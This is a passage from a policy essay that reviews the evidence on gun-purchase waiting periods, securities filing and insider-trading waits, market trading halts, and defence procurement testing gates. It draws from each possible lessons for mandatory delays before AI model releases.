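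One weakness is that states choose when to pass gun laws, perhaps in response to violence that would have changed anyway. The federal Brady Act avoids part of this problem. From February 1994 to November 1998, it imposed background checks and a five-day wait on handgun sales by licensed dealers, except in states that qualified for an exemption or had an instant check. Luca and colleagues count 19 states that had a waiting period only because of the Act. The table gives their main estimates, with 95 per cent ranges calculated from their standard errors.

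| Comparison | Gun homicides | Gun suicides |
|---|---|---|
| All changes in the law, 1977–2014 | −17% (−28 to −5) | −7% (−10 to −4) |
| Brady Act period, 1990–1998 | −17% (−27 to −5) | −6% (−10 to −2) |
| All changes, allowing each state its own trend | −12% (−20 to −3) | −1% (−4 to +2) |

The homicide estimate is negative in every row, but the ranges are wide. Luca and colleagues calculate that existing waits prevented about 750 gun homicides a year, but the range in the first row runs from under 200 to about 1,400. The Brady result also depends on whether the model includes background checks. With the wait as the only policy, the estimated fall was about 10 per cent and could easily have been due to chance. When the researchers added background checks, the estimated fall was 16 per cent and statistically significant.

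The suicide estimate is less robust, because it nearly disappears when the model allows each state its own long-term trend. In that version, suicides without a gun also rose by about 5 per cent, so some people may have used other methods. Luca and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for everything that changed differently across states, such as policing, drug use and exposure to lead.

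### Later estimates

Donohue and colleagues found a flaw in the older statistical method. When states adopt a law in different years, the method sometimes compares a later adopter with an earlier one, whose deaths may still be changing because of its own law. Using county data from 1987 to 2019, they compared each change in the law only with places whose law stayed the same, and found that gun suicides fell by 3.3 per cent among all adults. The older method produced a fall of 7 per cent from much the same data, so Luca's suicide estimate may be about double the true figure. The same flaw could have distorted the homicide estimate, but Donohue and colleagues studied only suicide.

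The evidence on homicide is weaker than the 17 per cent suggests. The study that UAB describes found fewer gun suicides but no consistent evidence that waiting periods reduce homicides. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimated that from the fifth year after a state adopts a wait, gun suicides are 2 per cent lower and gun homicides 1 per cent lower. Its 95 per cent ranges run from a 9 per cent fall to a 6 per cent rise for suicide, and from a 13 per cent fall to a 14 per cent rise for homicide. It also estimated that total gun deaths are 5 per cent lower. Suicides and homicides make up nearly all gun deaths, so that figure is hard to reconcile with the two smaller ones, and none of the three is precise enough to establish whether waiting periods reduce gun deaths.

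Arnold and Priestley (2025), in *Do Gun‐Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?*, found that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by about 5 per cent and all suicides by about 2 per cent, but counties within 50 miles of a state without a waiting period showed no significant reduction. This is probably because people there can drive across the border and buy a gun the same day.

The largest recent estimate is also the least convincing. Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S*, used county data from 1959 to 2019 and found that waits cut gun suicides by 12 per cent, or 0.92 deaths per 100,000 people. But they also report a fall of 14.4 deaths per 100,000 among white people, who make up most of the population. The two figures can both be right only if gun suicides rose enormously among everyone else. When states repealed their waits, suicides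 without a gun rose by 12.6 per cent and gun suicides by only 4.5 per cent. A gun law is unlikely to have caused that pattern, so something else was probably changing in those states.

*What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports how the research organisation RAND (2026) graded the evidence on waiting periods in the fifth edition of its gun policy review, which covers 207 studies. RAND found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides, and limited evidence that they reduce total suicides and gun homicides. It gave its top grade, "supportive", to safe-storage laws but not to waiting periods.

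The best available estimate is probably that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by 3 to 5 per cent. The reduction in gun homicides could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a sixth.

### Impulse or time for checks?

Waiting periods and background checks often took effect together, so their effects are hard to separate. But some states had an instant check without a wait, and after November 1998 an instant national check replaced the federal waiting period. Many states then dropped their own waits while the checks continued. Luca and colleagues used these differences to estimate the effect of each policy separately. In the long comparison, background checks were associated with a 2 per cent rise in gun homicides, with a range from a 17 per cent fall to a 26 per cent rise. The checks therefore don't seem to explain the result, though the range includes a sizeable benefit.

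Another problem is that the model includes whether a state requires a background check but not how long officials have to complete it. A seven-day wait gives them more time to find a disqualifying record before the buyer takes the gun. If that extra time prevented a murder, the estimated effect of the wait would include the benefit, even though it came from the check.

For suicide, the impulse explanation looks stronger. A background check screens for legal disqualifications, and many suicidal buyers presumably have none. Donohue and colleagues found the clearest effect among people aged 21 to 34, whose gun suicides fell by 6.1 per cent. Among older people, gun suicides fell by less than 3 per cent, which could have been chance. NBER's *Impulsivity, Firearm Purchase Delay Laws, and Suicides* (2024) notes that the age pattern remained after the researchers accounted for gun ownership, which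 may be lower among younger people.

Donohue and colleagues concluded that young adults are more impulsive about suicide. This is partly true by definition, because they call a suicide impulsive if a delay in getting a gun could have prevented it. Hadah and colleagues found the opposite age pattern, with a 40 per cent fall among people over 55, but their subgroup estimates are the weakest part of their paper.

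The evidence on violence towards others is less direct. Luca and colleagues cite research showing that domestic violence rises by 10 per cent after the local American football team suffers an upset loss. This indicates that a passing mood can lead to violence, but it doesn't show that such moods make people buy guns. A wait might also outlast an opportunity to attack someone, or deter a buyer before they have reconsidered. Death statistics can't show whether a wait prevented violence in one of these ways or by letting a mood pass.

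If the impulse explanation is right, most of the benefit should come in the first few days. *Trends and Disparities* reports that waits of two to seven days seem most effective. Hadah and colleagues found that each extra day reduced gun suicides further, but the effect was largest in the same doubtful subgroups. None of this gives much support for a wait of several weeks.

### Existing owners, people in danger and the courts

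A waiting period does little to restrain someone who already has a gun. Rebecca Scott, who challenged New Mexico's seven-day wait in court, owned several guns but still had to wait for another, according to AmmoLand's *Court Finds New Mexico’s 7-Day Waiting Period Violates 2A* (2025). Lawmakers could exempt people who can prove they already own a gun, but New Mexico did not.

Other buyers need protection immediately. AmmoLand, a gun-rights outlet, says that stalkers have killed people who were waiting for a gun. The estimates in the homicide studies already include such deaths, but a wait that saves lives overall may still lead to the death of someone who had good reason to hurry. A waiver for people who can show they are in danger would answer much of this objection, though it would add some paperwork and perhaps lead to some false claims.

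New Mexico's law had no such waiver. A federal district judge refused to suspend it, reasoning that a seven-day wait to acquire a gun did not infringe the right to keep or bear one. In August 2025, the Tenth Circuit's *Ortega v. Lujan Grisham* (2025) reversed that decision, holding that the law was probably unconstitutional. The appeals court objected that the state needed no individual reason to think a buyer dangerous, and that even people with earlier background checks or security clearances had to wait. One judge dissented, estimating that the law would save about 37 lives a year, as quoted in the Office of the Governor of New Mexico's *Gov. Lujan Grisham statement on court ruling against 7-day waiting period* (2025).

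The full appeals court declined to rehear the case, according to Mountain States Legal Foundation's *Major Win*. On 20 November 2026, NRA-ILA, the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, reported that the state's attorney general had agreed to a preliminary injunction in a related case. Four days later, *New Mexico's Gun Waiting Period Gets Shut Down in Federal Court* (Edwards, 2026) reported that a federal court had halted the law. Colorado is in the same circuit but was still defending its three-day wait in August 2026, according to *Colorado Makes Arguments Defending Waiting Period in Court* (Knighton, 2026).

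### From gun buyers to AI developers

A wait meant to let an impulse pass does little about planned violence or an AI release planned months ahead. The man who killed 18 people in Lewiston, Maine, in October 2023 had bought the gun he used more than three months earlier and already owned others, according to Halbrook's *A Tale of Two Waiting Periods* (2026). A week's wait would not have changed his timing. Defence procurement, which requires tests before full production, may be a better model for planned releases.

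A rule aimed at impulsive decisions could start the waiting period when a company moves a launch date earlier to respond to a rival. It could exempt launches that keep to their original schedule.

The gun evidence supports putting the delay before an irreversible act, such as publishing a model's weights. Unlike a right to cancel, such a wait applies even if no one has doubts. It would be harder to enforce than a handgun waiting period, because a gun dealer keeps the gun until the wait is over, while a developer already has its own model. Someone outside the company would need a way to block an early release, or at least to detect and punish it.

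Staff who already use a model inside the company are like existing gun owners, since a wait before public release does not affect them. The problem of state borders could be worse for AI, since anyone can download published weights without travelling. One country's waiting period would achieve little if a developer elsewhere could publish a similar model immediately.

The benefit of a mandatory delay would also be much harder to measure for AI deployment. Almost 49,000 people died from gun injuries in the United States in 2021, and researchers with decades of such data still disagree about whether waiting periods reduce homicides. AI developers make too few major releases for anyone to detect an improvement of 3 or 5 per cent in their decisions.

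## Securities markets: waiting periods, trading halts and insider plans

American securities law makes companies wait before they sell new shares and gives executives a reason to wait before they sell their own. In both cases the seller knows more than the buyer. Stock exchanges also halt all trading temporarily when prices fall very fast. The rules for companies and executives combine delay with disclosure, so a good result may come from the disclosure rather than the delay.

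### Twenty days between filing and sale

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement, a document describing its business, finances and risks. The U.S. Code makes it illegal to offer the shares before filing. After filing, the company can present the offer to investors and give them a draft prospectus, but it can't complete a sale until the statement takes effect. Under *15 USC 77h*, that happens on the twentieth day after filing, or earlier if the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, allows it.

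By default, the company may sell on day 20 if the SEC does not act. Most companies selling shares for the first time give this up by including a delaying amendment, a short statement that keeps the filing from taking effect until the SEC declares it effective. SEC staff read the document and send comments, perhaps asking how the company counts its revenue, and the company files corrected versions until the staff have no more questions. It then asks for acceleration, an earlier effective date. The SEC's general policy, set out in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, is to grant this as soon as possible. The wait therefore depends on the number of rounds of comments, and it often lasts well beyond 20 days.

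Companies accept this partly because they like to set the share price just before the sale, and Rule 430A lets them leave the price out of a filing that the SEC declares effective. A company relying on the automatic date had to file its final price and then wait another 20 days, according to Fenwick's *SEC Allows Registration Statements to Take Effect During Government Shutdown* (2025), and the market could move a long way in that time.

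The SEC (1957) explains that "the purpose of the Act is to get the information to the public", and that investors must judge for themselves. The SEC doesn't decide whether the shares are a good investment, so the system relies mainly on disclosure. The delay gives people time to read the filing before they buy, and gives SEC staff time to ask for facts that the company left out.

### A clock with nobody reading

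During the 43-day federal government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, SEC staff could not review filings, comment on them or declare them effective, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025), but the 20-day waiting period could still run. On 9 October the staff removed the obstacle over prices by announcing that they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that omitted the price and let the 20 days expire, as Morrison Foerster's *What to Know About the Effect of the U.S. Government Shutdown* (2025) reports. A company that dropped its delaying amendment on 10 October could sell shares on the 30th without further review, though it was still legally responsible for the accuracy of its filing.

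Companies had used the automatic date before. *Government Shutdown Blues* (2025) reports that many removed their delaying amendments during the 2018–19 shutdown, and that many restored them when the SEC reopened. They may have valued the staff's comments, or only wanted to regain the option of setting their price late, which the SEC did not yet allow without its approval.

Companies filed more than 900 registration statements during the 2025 government shutdown, and SEC staff returned to a large backlog, according to Goodwin's *Division of Corporation Finance Guidance on Operations After the Government Shutdown* (2025). That total includes companies that filed and waited for review, so it doesn't measure how many sold shares without one.

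The shutdown gives researchers a rare chance to find out what staff review contributes. They could compare the later losses of investors who bought shares in unreviewed offerings with those of investors in reviewed ones. The comparison would be imperfect because companies chose which route to take, and those that had answered most of the staff's questions before October had less reason to wait.

An AI law could copy this arrangement by requiring a developer to file its safety case and test results some weeks before releasing a model, so that outside researchers have time to look for mistakes. Investors who dislike a filing can refuse to buy the shares, but outsiders harmed by a model have no such choice. Publication alone would protect them much less than it protects investors, so a regulator would probably need the power to judge the model itself.

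The law would also have to specify what happens when reviewers are absent. If a developer could release its model as soon as the waiting period ended, a government shutdown over a budget dispute in Congress could allow a release that no one had reviewed. Pausing the waiting period during a shutdown would prevent that, but in 2025 it would have delayed every release by six weeks, including harmless ones.

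Under the Securities Act, an amendment filed during the 20-day waiting period restarts the wait unless the SEC consents to the amendment. The same rule for AI would stop a developer from filing papers on one model and releasing another, but it might also discourage late safety repairs. The reviewer could consent to such repairs so that they don't restart the wait.

### Fifteen minutes for the whole market

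US exchanges stop trading in all shares when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent below the previous day's close. The first two halts last 15 minutes each, and the third lasts for the rest of the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply after 3:25 in the afternoon, close to the end of normal trading.

The SEC introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. Only one occurred before the pandemic, on 27 October 1997, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* (2020). The stock exchange IEX (2020) explains that the thresholds were later narrowed and that the S&P 500 replaced the Dow Jones index, partly because it was better for coordinating halts in shares and futures. The S&P 500 fell 7 per cent on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, and trading stopped each time.

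Any benefit of a trading halt comes from the pause itself or from news that arrives during it, because a halt doesn't require anyone to publish or review anything. The pause gives traders time to check whether a strange price is a mistake, and gives buyers time to raise money to buy at low prices.

The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found that after the trading halts of March 2020, returns stabilised on average, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. The body has an interest in this conclusion, because the exchanges' own rules prescribe the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found more mixed effects. Immediately after trading resumed, prices swung more widely and the gap between buying and selling prices grew. But people also traded more, and they bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest.

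Researchers can't easily tell what would have happened without a pause, because a market-wide halt stops trading in every American share and leaves none on the same exchanges for comparison. The halts may have made the falls more orderly, but they didn't prevent them. On three of the four days the index closed lower than it was when trading stopped, and on 16 March it ended the day down 12 per cent.

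Fifteen minutes is long enough to change an order but leaves very little time to reconsider a decision properly. When the SEC asked the exchanges in September 2020 to study the four halts, they needed until the end of March 2021 to submit the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

### Selling before the gate closes

A known threshold for halting trading might cause the panic it is supposed to stop, which economists call the magnet effect. If trading halts when the index is down 7 per cent, a trader who sees it down 6 per cent may sell immediately for fear of being unable to sell later. Other traders can reason the same way, and their combined selling can push the index down to the threshold.

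The World Federation of Exchanges found the opposite for March 2020, when traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts. Perhaps a 15-minute halt was too short to worry them much. They may also have wanted to avoid being halfway through a large trade when the market stopped.

China had a much worse experience in January 2016, when a new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. On two of the first four trading days, the market reached the first threshold, reopened and fell to the second within minutes. The regulator then suspended the rule. Prices were already falling for other reasons, so this doesn't prove that the rule caused the rush to sell. But anyone who hesitated after the short halt risked being unable to sell until the next day, and the second threshold was only two percentage points below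 the first, compared with six in the United States.

An automatic halt could suit a hosted AI model. For example, the developer might have to suspend a new model for a few days if confirmed break-ins by people using it passed a set number. The halt would take effect before executives had time to argue about lost revenue. However, no single trader controls the S&P 500, while a developer can often influence this count by investigating fewer reports or taking longer to confirm them. Someone outside the company should therefore count the break-ins.

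The calm before the American halts is weak evidence that developers wouldn't rush to avoid a delay. Missing 15 minutes of trading usually costs little, but waiting 60 days to release a model could cost a company a lot. If the wait applied only to models above a capability threshold, a developer might stop training just below the threshold or put off the test that would show the model had crossed it. A company that expected to cross the threshold soon might also release an earlier version before finishing its checks.

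### Why executives have to wait

Company executives receive much of their pay in shares and often know important news before investors do, but selling shares on the basis of that news is illegal. In 2000 the SEC adopted Rule 10b5-1, which gives executives a legal defence if they arranged their trades in advance. An executive who knows no important secrets in January can instruct a broker to sell 1,000 shares a month, and the sales may continue even if the executive learns bad news in April.

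The original rule had no minimum wait, so an executive could adopt a plan and sell on the same day. The executive could also cancel the plan at any time, even after learning good news. *Gaming the System* (Larcker, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) examined 20,595 of these plans, covering $105.3 billion of sales between January 2016 and May 2020. It compared each company's shares with others in its industry over the six months after the first planned sale. If the shares did worse, the executive had avoided a loss by selling.

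| Time from adopting the plan to the first sale | Share of plans | Later return compared with the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 30 days | about 14% | −2.5% |
| 30 to 60 days | about 25% | −1.5% |
| More than 60 days | about 61% | no sign of avoided losses |

The median sale in the fastest plans was $573,000, so a relative fall of 2.5 per cent saved the executive roughly $14,000. Plans with only one sale were more suspicious. When that sale came soon after adoption, the shares later fell 4 per cent behind their industry. Executives with single-sale plans avoided losses on average even when they waited longer to sell. Larcker and colleagues say they can't infer from these averages that any particular sale was improper.

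Outsiders knew little about these plans at the time. Executives had to report plan dates only when they sold restricted shares, and 99 per cent of the forms they filed were on paper. The SEC kept the paper forms in a reading room and destroyed them after 90 days. The researchers bought their data from a company that scanned the forms.

The SEC explained its waiting period for executives' trading plans in the Federal Register (2022). An outsider can rarely prove what an executive knew when adopting a plan, so the SEC made executives wait to trade until that knowledge was likely to be out of date. It first proposed 120 days. A quarter lasts about 90 days and companies publish their results about 30 days later on average, so even a plan adopted on the first day of a quarter would usually produce no sales until investors had seen that quarter's results. Many companies and law firms called this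 too long, and some proposed 30 days, while four senators wanted 180. One law firm asked for an exception for executives in financial hardship.

Under the final rule, directors and officers must wait 90 days, or until two business days after the company files its financial report for the quarter, whichever is later. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the wait cannot exceed 120 days. If an executive adopts a plan on 1 February and the company files its report on Monday 5 May, the 90 days end on 2 May, but the executive must wait until 7 May.

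The length of the waiting period therefore depends on companies reporting every quarter. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting them report only twice a year and warned that this would raise questions about how long to pause executives' trades, according to Bloomberg Government's *Insider Trading Anxiety Muddles SEC's Semiannual Reporting Push* (2026). Unless the SEC also changed the 120-day limit, an executive who adopted a plan in January could sell in May, months before investors saw the company's half-year report.

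### Did the wait reduce insiders' profits?

Executives mostly complied with the waiting period. Kim, Kim and Rajgopal (2025) studied 174,634 sales by officers and directors from 2021 to 2024 in *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment*. Among planned sales with a known adoption date, the share within 90 days of adoption fell from 31.1 per cent to 1.7 per cent. Most of these sales moved to between 90 and 120 days after adoption, so executives waited about as long as the rule required.

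Kim and colleagues also found that planned sales became less suspicious after the reform. Executives were 3.4 percentage points less likely to sell before disappointing earnings, and share returns in the 180 days after a planned sale were 6.3 points higher, which means sellers were avoiding smaller losses.

The wait alone can't explain that second figure. By Larcker's numbers, removing every avoided loss in plans that began within 60 days would have raised the average return after a first sale by only about 0.7 points (14 per cent of 2.5 plus 25 per cent of 1.5). The two studies measure returns differently, but a ninefold gap probably also reflects other changes, such as the sharp fall in share prices in 2022 and their strong rise after the reform. Kim and colleagues allowed for such changes by comparing planned sales with unplanned ones, and returns still rose more after the planned sales.

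Divakaruni, Hvide and Tveiten (2025), in *Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading*, reached a much less favourable conclusion from 158,000 sales. They agree that early planned sales had been unusually profitable and that the reform ended them, but find that executives' abnormal returns did not decline. They suggest that some insiders had already been restraining themselves, and that others changed their suspicious trades to fall just within the new rule. The cluster of sales just after 90 days fits the second explanation, although it would also appear if honest executives sold as soon as they could.

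Other executives may have stopped using plans. The rule doesn't forbid early sales, but insiders who sell early lose the legal defence. Among insiders who had previously sold within 90 days of adopting a plan, the share of sales made under plans fell by 8.6 percentage points more than among other insiders. Kim and colleagues think this was mainly because planned sales fell, not because insiders switched to unplanned ones, but they also found signs that this group kept trading opportunistically outside plans.

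*Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform* (Honigsberg and Jackson, 2026) offers another explanation for the improvement, which is that companies were tightening their own controls on executives' trades in the same years, often on their lawyers' advice. The improvement was greatest at companies whose earlier trades suggested weak controls, where either the new wait or better supervision would have had the most effect.

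### Separating delay from disclosure

The 2022 reform also required companies to disclose executives' plans in their quarterly reports. The waiting period usually lasts until after the report for the quarter in which the executive adopted the plan, so investors can often learn about a plan before its first sale. A fall in suspicious selling could therefore come from the delay, the disclosure or both.

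Older data suggest that delay matters by itself, because Larcker and colleagues found no avoided losses after 60 days, at a time when most plans were secret. But those executives chose to wait, and people with nothing to hide may have been more willing to do so.

Two other parts of the reform changed disclosure rules without imposing a wait. Executives used to report gifts of shares long afterwards, so they could backdate a gift to a day when the price was high and claim a larger tax benefit. They now have two business days to report it. Kim and colleagues found that prices no longer fall after the reported date, so prompt disclosure seems to have been enough to stop the backdating. Companies must also disclose cancelled plans, but only in their next quarterly or annual report, and share prices still tend to rise after executives cancel planned sales. Kim and colleagues suggest that faster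 disclosure might discourage such cancellations too.

Disclosure can even make a longer delay harmful. In *Disclosing and cooling-off*, Yang models an insider whose private information slowly goes out of date. If the insider's trade is secret, a longer wait helps small investors because the insider's advantage shrinks. But if the insider must announce the trade in advance, the announcement already removes the unusual profit. A longer wait then only keeps the insider's information out of the share price, and better-informed traders can use it against small investors in the meantime. Kim and colleagues found a possible sign of this harm. After the reform, share prices at the companies it affected most reflected information somewhat less well.

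Like an executive trading company shares, an AI developer releasing a model has private knowledge, such as a test the model failed. A waiting period works for executives because their information loses its value once the company publishes its results. But an undisclosed flaw in a model is just as dangerous after 90 days. A delay for AI would work in a similar way only if it began when the developer published its test results, giving outsiders time to examine them.

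Lawmakers could also copy the legal defence, protecting developers from some lawsuits only if they publish their results and then wait before release. This would avoid an outright ban on immediate release, but the developers with the most to hide might give up the protection, as some executives seem to have done.

Any new delay can also set off a rush to act before it starts. The SEC proposed its reform in December 2021, and plans that executives adopted before 27 February 2023 were exempt from the wait. Planned sales peaked at 61 per cent of all insider sales in the third quarter of 2021, soon after the SEC's chair announced that changes were coming, but Kim and colleagues found that this happened because unplanned sales fell, not because planned ones rose. Executives could still sell after the reform, though more slowly, whereas a developer racing a rival might gain much more by releasing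 a model before the rule began. Lawmakers could reduce that temptation by also requiring developers to publish test results for models released in the months before the start date.

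## Defence procurement: tests and reports required before full production

Most rules that delay US Department of Defense weapons programmes hold them back until somebody has produced evidence, such as a field test or a new cost estimate. The department plans new weapons years ahead, so it has little use for a delay that lets an impulse pass, as a handgun waiting period does. These requirements resemble the gates that people propose for AI models, and Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has followed their results for decades.

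### Three milestones without a clock

The full rules cover only the largest programmes, those above $525 million for research or $3.065 billion for procurement in 2020 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). A senior official must approve such a programme before it develops the technology (Milestone A), before it engineers the weapon in full (Milestone B), and before it starts production, at first in small numbers (Milestone C).

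The milestones have no minimum waiting time, but the documents they require make them slow. GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (2015) reports that programmes spent an average of more than two years and 5,600 staff days preparing documents for their latest milestone. Officials thought only about half of the requirements were of high value. Up to 56 organisations at eight levels could review the documents, and GAO found that review took about half of the time. A milestone with no waiting period can therefore delay a programme much longer than a 60-day wait would, and much of that delay may produce no new information about the weapon.

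Three other rules can stop a programme or a sale.

| Rule | What triggers it | What must happen | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | A plan to go beyond low-rate production | Field tests and a report to Congress | Full production stays blocked |
| Nunn-McCurdy Act | A large rise in the cost of each weapon | A new cost estimate and a signed certification | The programme ends |
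| Arms-export notice | Formal notice to Congress | Nothing further | The sale goes ahead |

Only the export notice sets a minimum time.

### The independent test director

According to the Office of Senator Warren (2026), Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed tests. The director works inside the Pentagon but reports directly to the defence secretary and to Congress.

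In an operational test, ordinary troops use the weapon in the field under realistic combat conditions. The armed service that wants the weapon runs the test. The law, as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, requires the director to approve the test plan and its funding in writing beforehand. The manufacturer's employees may not take part unless they would also work on the weapon in combat, and computer modelling alone doesn't count as a test.

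Afterwards the director reports whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The report goes to the defence secretary, two under secretaries and the congressional defence committees. The committees must receive exactly the text that the secretary received, though the secretary may add comments.

The department may not make a final decision to go beyond low-rate production until the committees have the report. But the director cannot veto that decision, and the department could legally approve full production the day after Congress receives the report, even if the report is damning. The director's influence depends on how reluctant the secretary is to go ahead despite a bad report that Congress has read.

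Delaying approval for full-rate production doesn't always stop the military from buying or using a weapon. The Patriot PAC-3 missile didn't meet all its key requirements in its 2002 operational test, so the Army put off the full-rate production decision. The Army then kept buying missiles without that decision for at least a decade, according to DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014). In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three allied airmen, though DOT&E doesn't attribute the deaths to the faults found in the test. The full-rate decision for the Reaper drone was delayed by more than seven years, but deliveries continued. If the department starts using a weapon before the final decision, the law requires only that DOT&E's director report as soon as practicable.

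### Paying for weapons before they work

The F-35 fighter is the best-known case of production starting before testing was finished. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that the department finished the original development programme in March 2024, over a decade late and $250 billion over the planned cost. The manufacturer had delivered hundreds of aircraft by then. The $250 billion includes cost growth of every kind, so only part of it can come from building aircraft too early.

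The Navy skipped a step with its Constellation frigates, ordering six ships for over $3.4 billion before completing their basic and functional design. In November 2025, after years of slow progress, it announced that it was ending work on four of them. The Army bought nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets in two versions that fell short of what soldiers needed, and most will go into storage.

An auditor chose these examples because they went badly. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions*, from 2006, found that nearly 80 per cent of the programmes it reviewed had not fully followed the recommended steps before starting development, so some successful programmes probably skipped steps too. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2017 RAND study that is more informative because it also looked at Air Force programmes with the lowest cost growth. The study found that programmes with extreme cost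 growth had typically received Milestone B approval too early.

### The Nunn-McCurdy Act and the Sentinel missile

The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 originally required the department only to report large cost overruns. In the debate on an earlier version, Senator John Tower compared such reports to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks", as the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* recounts.

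Under the act, the department compares the cost of each weapon with the original estimate and the current one, which it may revise at certain points. A rise of 15 per cent over the current estimate or 30 per cent over the original is a significant breach, and the department must notify Congress. A rise of 25 per cent over the current estimate or 50 per cent over the original is a critical breach. Suppose the Army first expected a missile to cost $10 million and later revised this to $12 million. A cost of $13 million would be a significant breach, and $15 million a critical one.

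In its defence act for 2006, Congress added the comparison with the original estimate because programmes could avoid a breach by revising the current estimate first. Eleven programmes then turned out to have significant breaches that the old comparison had not shown.

Since 2009 a critical breach has ended the programme by default. To save it, the defence secretary must send Congress a certification within 60 days of the date when a detailed cost report is due. PolicyRisk's *Breach of critical cost growth threshold* lists the five required findings:

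- The programme is essential to national security.
- No cheaper alternative would provide acceptable capability.
- The Pentagon's cost-assessment director considers the new estimate reasonable.
- The programme matters more than those that will lose money to pay for it.
- Its managers can control further costs.

If the secretary doesn't submit the certification, the department may not commit money to major contracts under the programme, according to the U.S. Code.

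On 18 January 2024, the Air Force notified Congress of a critical cost breach by Sentinel, the missile that will replace the 1970s Minuteman III nuclear missiles. The deadline for the review depended on the date of the president's budget and fell in July. In April, William LaPlante, the under secretary in charge of the review, said cancellation was still possible. Air Force leaders had repeatedly said Sentinel must continue, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MH-139 Suffers ‘Critical’ Cost Breach; Sentinel ‘Halfway’ Through Its Review*.

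The department announced on 8 July, 172 days after the notice, that LaPlante had certified the programme. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *Department of Defense announces results of Sentinel Nunn-McCurdy Review* put the cost of a modified Sentinel at $140.9 billion, 81 per cent above the September 2020 estimate, which must have been about $78 billion. LaPlante also withdrew Sentinel's Milestone B approval and ordered the Air Force to restructure the programme. Air Force Materiel Command reported that the restructuring was still under way in June 2026, when the Air Force broke ground on a utility corridor for the missile in Nebraska.

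Few reviews end in cancellation. Programmes had 24 critical breaches from 2007 to 2015, and the Congressional Research Service names only three programmes cancelled as a result, two helicopters and a radio. The true number may be higher, because DOT&E lists other programmes with breaches that the department cancelled later, such as an amphibious vehicle for the Marines. In June 2010 the department certified six programmes together, including the F-35 (Garamone, 2010, *Six Programs Certified for Oversight Under Nunn-McCurdy Law*). The secretary is judging his own department's programme, often after spending most of the development money. More than half of all breaches from 2007 to 2015 came during production, when a programme has fewer options for restructuring, as GAO noted in 2011.

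The cost trigger is also sometimes unreliable. When the Air Force cut an order for small bombs from 24,000 to 12,600, each bomb became slightly cheaper to buy. But the development costs were spread over fewer bombs, so the official unit cost rose by 17 per cent and the programme had a significant breach. In another case, a programme manager reportedly said the Marines had cut a planned purchase of attack helicopters from 105 to 58 to avoid a critical breach.

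Breaches fell from about 5.7 a year between 1997 and 2009 to 2.4 a year in the decade from 2012. By 2016, few analysts credited the act for the fall in cost growth.

### Thirty days' notice of an arms sale

Before a large arms export, the president must notify Congress and wait 30 days, or 15 for sales to NATO members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand. Congress can pass a resolution of disapproval in that time, but Kerr (2024), in *Arms Sales*, and Giroti (2026), in *Made in the U.S.A*, both reported that it had never blocked a sale this way.

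The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* counted 274 resolutions introduced since 1974 to block arms sales. The original procedure used a concurrent resolution, which both houses pass without the president's signature. Since 1986 Congress has had to enact a joint resolution, which the president can veto. A president who proposed the sale will probably veto it, and opponents then need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override the veto.

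A longer notice period would do little about that, because Congress can already pass a law to stop a sale at any time until delivery. The record may understate Congress's influence, though. Administrations usually consult committee leaders informally before giving formal notice, and may change or postpone a sale that the leaders oppose.

Giroti proposes reversing the default so that a sale needs a joint resolution of approval. Project On Government Oversight's *Amend the Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight* similarly proposes that a programme with a critical breach should need Congress's explicit approval to continue. Under either change, the executive could not proceed unless Congress acted, so a Congress too busy or divided to vote could block a sale or a weapon that most of its members support.

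### Do the gates make weapons late?

GAO reports that major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, and that the average rose again in 2026. The House Armed Services Committee's *Acquisition Reform Legislative Summary* argues that by the time a weapon arrives, the threat has changed and the technology is outdated. Soldiers rely on old equipment while they wait, so a slow decision can also lead to deaths.

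DOT&E examined 115 programmes that were at least six months late to see how far testing was to blame. Problems with running the tests, such as a missing ship or target, contributed to delays in 26 programmes, all of which had at least one other cause. In 87 programmes, testing found a fault in the weapon that the programme had to address. These findings are a reasonable defence of the tests, though they come from the office that oversees testing. The study counts the programmes each cause affected, not the months it added, and it doesn't measure the burden of milestone paperwork.

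GAO's *Defense Acquisition Reform* largely blames a rigid sequence in which the department fixes a weapon's cost, schedule and performance before anyone has tested the critical technology. GAO points to companies that reconsider each product at least every six months, test prototypes with users early and hold back the largest sums until a basic version has a validated design. It doesn't recommend less testing. A final test is more likely to cause a long delay if it is the first realistic one.

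### Fewer testers and a way around the test

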